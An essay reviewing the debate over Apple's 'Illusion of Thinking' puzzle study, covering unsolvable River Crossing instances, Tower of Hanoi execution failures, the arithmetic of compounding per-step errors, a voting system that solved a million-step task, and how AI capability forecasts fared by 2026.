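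### Rivers that cannot be crossed

Opus and Lawsen were right about River Crossing. Apple's June version included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that held three people, and these have no solution.

The reason is that once there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank can hold only complete pairs. A three-person boat can then take one pair over, but a pair has to bring it back, which leaves the same number of people on each bank as before. The group can finish only if all the agents still on the near bank cross together. The trip that first puts agents on the far bank can carry at most three, and after one pair has brought the boat back, two pairs remain there. If there are five pairs in all, the three agents left on the near bank fit in the boat, but with six pairs, four agents are left, which is too many for one trip.

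A boat for four removes the difficulty, because two pairs can cross and one pair can return. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give the general rule that a puzzle with *N* pairs and a boat for *k* people is solvable if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2k − 1.

Both versions of The Illusion of Thinking describe a boat that holds two people for puzzles with up to three pairs and three people for larger puzzles. Puzzles with six or more pairs are impossible with that boat, but a model that correctly said so could not have scored a point. In the November revision, Shojaee and colleagues write that the "optimal boat capacity" is four from six pairs upward, that this changes the structure of the puzzle, and that they have therefore kept only the smaller sizes. This is a roundabout way to correct the mistake of including impossible puzzles.

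They argue more convincingly that their main finding holds even without the impossible puzzles. Most of the models already failed at three pairs with a boat for two, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that a model that can make 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi fails at River Crossing because examples with more than two pairs are rare on the web, so the models may not have met or memorised them. This is surprising for the three-pair puzzle, which is an old riddle about three jealous husbands with the characters changed. It is also closely related to the well-known missionaries and cannibals puzzle, as the paper mentions. Rarity could still matter if the models depend on the wording, because actors and agents are less common characters in such puzzles.

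Opus and Lawsen give a simpler explanation. Anyone who knows the method for Tower of Hanoi can use it to work out each move, whereas River Crossing requires trying out possibilities and checking them against the rules. Shojaee and colleagues reply that an 11-move River Crossing puzzle has far fewer possibilities to search than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi. This reply works only if the models solved Tower of Hanoi by searching, which a model that knows the method doesn't need to do.

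Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also re-ran River Crossing with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and ten trials of each. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This takes nearly 200 crossings, but it is easier than its length suggests because the same two trips can be repeated until everyone is over. The model used the most tokens and succeeded least often with five pairs and a boat for three, which is the most pairs that a boat of that size can get across.

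Gemini had little trouble with puzzles that used a two-person boat. These puzzles can be solved only with two or three pairs, the sizes at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed. The failure at three pairs was therefore a real weakness of the models Apple tested, but Gemini, a reasoning model released the same year, did not share it.

### Re-runs in 2026

Tower of Hanoi has remained difficult for longer. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended Apple's approach to nine puzzles and reported the same sharp collapse at larger sizes. The models it tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested, and two newer Chinese reasoning models, Kimi K2 and Qwen Plus. The result shows that the collapse wasn't peculiar to Apple's set-up, but it is weak evidence about current models, because all three date from 2025 and are well behind the strongest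 models of late 2026.

In Apple's design, larger puzzles also needed longer answers. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separated the two by keeping the number of disks at ten and varying how many of the first moves the model had to give. The disks' labels were randomly shuffled so that a memorised solution would not work. As the number of moves grew, accuracy collapsed in the same way, which the paper attributes to an accumulation of small random errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

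Other researchers now use the puzzles mainly to test whether a model can carry out a method it already has. The prompts in *LEAD* (2026) include the best strategy for both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and the model must write out each move and the resulting position.

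## Carrying out long procedures, and what this implies for forecasts

A model that makes a wrong move partway through a puzzle may not know the method, or may know it but slip while carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues tried to tell these apart by putting a solution algorithm in the prompt. They expected this to help, because working out a method should take much more computation than following one. But the models' accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without the algorithm.

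The algorithm for Tower of Hanoi determines every move, so the solver never has to choose between moves. The solver moves the smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then puts the smaller ones back on top, using the same method for each smaller stack.

Lawrence Chan thought that supplying the algorithm made no difference because the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues responded by repeating the test with Checker Jumping, whose algorithm they thought less familiar, and again found no real improvement. But the algorithm they supplied for checkers is a trial-and-error search that tries every slide and jump in turn and backs up from dead ends, which adds little to the rules of the puzzle. So only the Tower of Hanoi result tests execution separately from finding a solution. It still shows a real failure, since models given the algorithm could not follow it for 255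 moves in a single answer.

### Writing a program instead

The comment by Opus and Lawsen contains errors, but it also includes a small experiment. Lawsen asked four models to write a Lua function that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Listing all 32,767 moves would take roughly 330,000 tokens, but the models answered in under 5,000. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" without giving figures, and he admits in a footnote that he ran too few trials for a firm result.

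The result is easy to believe because this program is a standard exercise for students. For the same reason, a model may just be remembering the program, which limits what the result can show. The same few lines also work for three disks or thirty, so making the puzzle larger no longer makes the task harder.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that tools raise a model's scores without improving its reasoning. They gave the example of a student who objects to doing integrals by hand in an exam because software can do them. The teacher already has the answers and is testing whether the student understands. They also asked how anyone could expect a model to write complex code if it can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps.

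Models have since learned to complete long software tasks without having mastered carrying out long procedures step by step. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours. The estimate is rough (the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours), but even tasks at the low end involve a lot of complex code.

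Chan asked why anyone should judge a language model apart from the tools people use it with, when chatbots such as ChatGPT can already run code. He added that he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake himself, and would write a script instead. Testing models without tools, as Apple did, makes sense for studying what happens inside a model. Chan's argument is more convincing for forecasting what AI will be able to do, because the people who use these models will let them use tools.

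The software surrounding a model can change its score a great deal. According to EconoTimes (2026), the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, recorded a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the foundation's standard setup, and 99.9% when a different adapter connected the model to the test.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Its chance of getting all *n* steps right is then *p*^*n*. For Tower of Hanoi this gives:

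| Disks | Moves | 99% per-step accuracy | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

Each extra disk about doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time solves most five-disk puzzles but almost no nine-disk ones. On a chart of accuracy against number of disks, this looks like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model is no worse at any single move.

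The same arithmetic makes small improvements in accuracy valuable. A model with per-step accuracy *p* has an even chance of finishing a task of ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the feasible task about ten times as long, but the gain from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly show on a test of single steps.

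Lawsen's comment includes a per-token version of this calculation. At 99.99% accuracy per token, a model has a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without error. At about ten tokens per move, this is nearly the same as solving ten disks with 99.9% accuracy per move. Lawsen rejects the idea that this shows a fundamental limit, because the argument assumes that models cannot notice their limitations and adapt.

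Apple's results only partly fit the simple formula. R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, which implies a success rate of about 3% at nine disks, or an average of less than one success in 25 answers. Its accuracy did collapse at nine disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell more steeply than the formula predicts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), reads Apple's chart as showing accuracy below 80% at seven disks and close to zero at eight. With a constant error rate, 80% accuracy at seven disks would fall to 64% at eight, and 50% would fall to 25%.

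Models sometimes made their first error earlier in a larger puzzle than in a smaller one (before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with ten). Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of inconsistent reasoning, but a constant error rate would also produce some cases like this by chance. If a model gets 1% of moves wrong, about 39% of its answers will contain an error in the first 50 moves and 37% will have none in the first 100, however many disks there are. A few such cases are therefore little evidence of inconsistent reasoning, though a consistent difference across many answers would count against a constant rate.

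Claude's results on small puzzles are better evidence. An error rate of 1% per move would have spoiled about 27% of its five-disk answers, but Claude got nearly all of them right, so its moves must have become less accurate as the puzzle grew. When Chan re-ran the test with nine or more disks, Claude wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed the wrong moves without working through them. A model that skips the working will make more mistakes from the start. Chan's test doesn't settle what went wrong at eight disks, where the full list is much shorter.

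### What happens over hundreds of steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed the need to plan. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tested got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best of them, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had less than a 50% chance of making no mistakes in 15 turns when it answered without thinking tokens.

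The models also became less accurate as they went along, contrary to the assumption of a constant error rate. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models did better with long records but were still prone to self-conditioning. Qwen3 models using thinking tokens did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

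Self-conditioning can't explain the first wrong move in one of Apple's lists, because the list contains no earlier mistake to imitate. It could explain why models seldom recover after a mistake, but Apple's main results came from reasoning models, and reasoning models seemed immune to self-conditioning in this experiment.

The researchers then measured how many additions a model could do in one answer while still getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude's about one in 2,000. Sinha and colleagues concluded that Apple had mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. Their task is easier than Tower of Hanoi in one important way, because a model can add numbers in any order or in groups, while each Tower of Hanoi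 move depends on the position after the previous move.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without thinking tokens, and made a new call for every move. In each call, they gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position.

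A model that errs once in a thousand steps has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. So the researchers sampled several answers for each move and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins a vote with a required lead of *k* with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

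With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the chance of finishing the puzzle is 99.9%. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

This calculation also assumes independent errors, and voting doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that very long or badly formatted answers were more often wrong, so they discarded them before counting votes. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting, but the system finished without an error.

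The researchers also found that the error rate for a single move stayed about the same as they added disks, so individual moves are probably no harder to work out in larger towers. The models in Apple's test seem to have failed because they had to produce a long solution in one go. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed at about eight disks even when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time. The voting and the strategy in the prompt may explain the difference.

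GPT-4.1-mini had help solving the puzzle. People chose the strategy and divided up the work, and ordinary software counted the votes and passed the position that the model had worked out to the next call. Still, the experiment shows that a reliable system can be built from an unreliable model.

### Marcus, Chan and the argument about timelines

Marcus drew the boldest conclusion from Apple's paper, that models like Claude or o3 had only a "truly remote" chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said anyone who saw language models as a direct route to an AGI that could transform society for the good was "kidding themselves". He based this on an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise well to cases like those in their training data but break down outside them. He thought Apple had now shown this for the newest reasoning models, on a puzzle that an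 AI program solved in 1957.

His evidence included the test that gave models the algorithm. Mirzadeh had told him that this test mattered because the model only had to follow the steps, and that the thinking the researchers saw from the models was "not logical and intelligent".

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus answered the main objections. One was that people also fail at eight disks. He replied that we build machines to do what we can't, and that nobody would accept a calculator that made human mistakes. He granted that output limits mattered for the largest puzzles, but said they didn't matter at eight disks. He called the models' ability to solve the puzzles with code a "huge win" for neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks with explicit rules and programs that he has long recommended.

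His best reply was that no one could know in advance which model was big enough for which problem, though he accepted that bigger models might do better. If a model succeeds at six disks and fails at eight, its users get little warning. The arithmetic of compounding errors supports his point, because a short test can easily miss an error rate that ruins a long task.

But it also undermines his forecast. If the models fail because they make a mistake every few hundred steps, then an ordinary improvement in accuracy will let them get further before failing, and we can't tell from the failure where the improvements will stop. Chan objected that people had been announcing fundamental limits of neural networks for some 60 years, with a poor record. To be convinced, he wanted a mathematical proof that applied in practice or a strong empirical trend, along with a reason why the limit would survive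 researchers' efforts to remove it. He said he might be persuaded, for example, if models stayed easily distracted by irrelevant details, or if their reliability stopped improving far below people's.

A year before Apple's puzzle paper, the essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024) explained why timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, depend on whether language models are capable of general reasoning. It defines general reasoning as careful step-by-step thinking that also works in new situations. The essay argues that if language models can't do this, and neither scale nor tools can make up for it, dangerous AGI is at least one major breakthrough away. If they can, it is much more plausible that continuing existing trends will lead to systems that do AI research.

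The essay gave a 65% chance, with great uncertainty, that the existing approach, with tools, would improve enough to do original AI research. It also mentioned a more mundane explanation for the failures. A system that gets 5% of steps wrong will fail a 15-step task more than half the time (its chance of success is 0.95^15, or about 46%), and if that is the whole problem, further scaling should fix it. According to a note added 18 months later, essentially all the sceptical evidence that had seemed most compelling had stopped applying to leading models within four months.

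### Forecasts and results

The biggest change since June 2025 has been in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the organisation Epoch AI, and the best score on it in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026). Later that month *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reported that it had solved the last problem in the set that no model had solved before. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score for a second version of the test, so the 2025 and 2026 scores are not strictly comparable, but a revision can hardly account for a gap of more than 90 points.

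Open problems are a harder test than those problems, which had known answers, of the view that models only recombine what they have seen. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes how badly forecasters misjudged AI's progress on them. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

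Marcus did worse on this question. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". A month earlier, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he had cited the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro as further support for Apple, because models scored zero on its hard problems. Todd reports that the best score on the benchmark had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd had forecast 23% for the end of 2026. The zero and the 53% may not cover the same problems, but the benchmark did not mark a lasting limit.

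Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment yet. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. By November they and their colleagues expected events to catch up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development.

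These results refute the prediction that systems built on language models would be confined to problems people had already solved. They also refute any forecast, based on the collapse at eight disks, that progress was about to stall. They don't show that a model can now write out a thousand moves in one answer without a mistake, because solving an open problem doesn't require that.

They also don't directly test Marcus's narrower claim, which was about language models "on their own". The systems that have done best often run code, check their work with other software and make many attempts. These methods are a great advantage in mathematics, because one correct proof is enough and a computer can check a formal one. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts would produce at least one correct proof more than 99% of the time. Marcus's worry about reliability still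 applies to tasks such as running a power grid, where a single mistake can matter more than any number of successes. But his narrower claim is no longer much of a guide to what AI will be able to do, because developers can add whatever tools help.

Epoch AI has since made a benchmark that limits the advantage of repeated attempts. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The system has a fixed budget, so a company can't raise its score just by paying for more tries.
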